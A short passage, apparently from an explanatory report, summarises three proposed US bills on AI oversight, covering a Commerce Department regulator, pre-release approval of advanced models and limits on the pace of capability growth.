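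Congress has three major proposals of this kind before it, none of which is law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would do the most to control the pace, by letting the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, by which time matching today's best model would cost roughly a tenth as much at the rates above.
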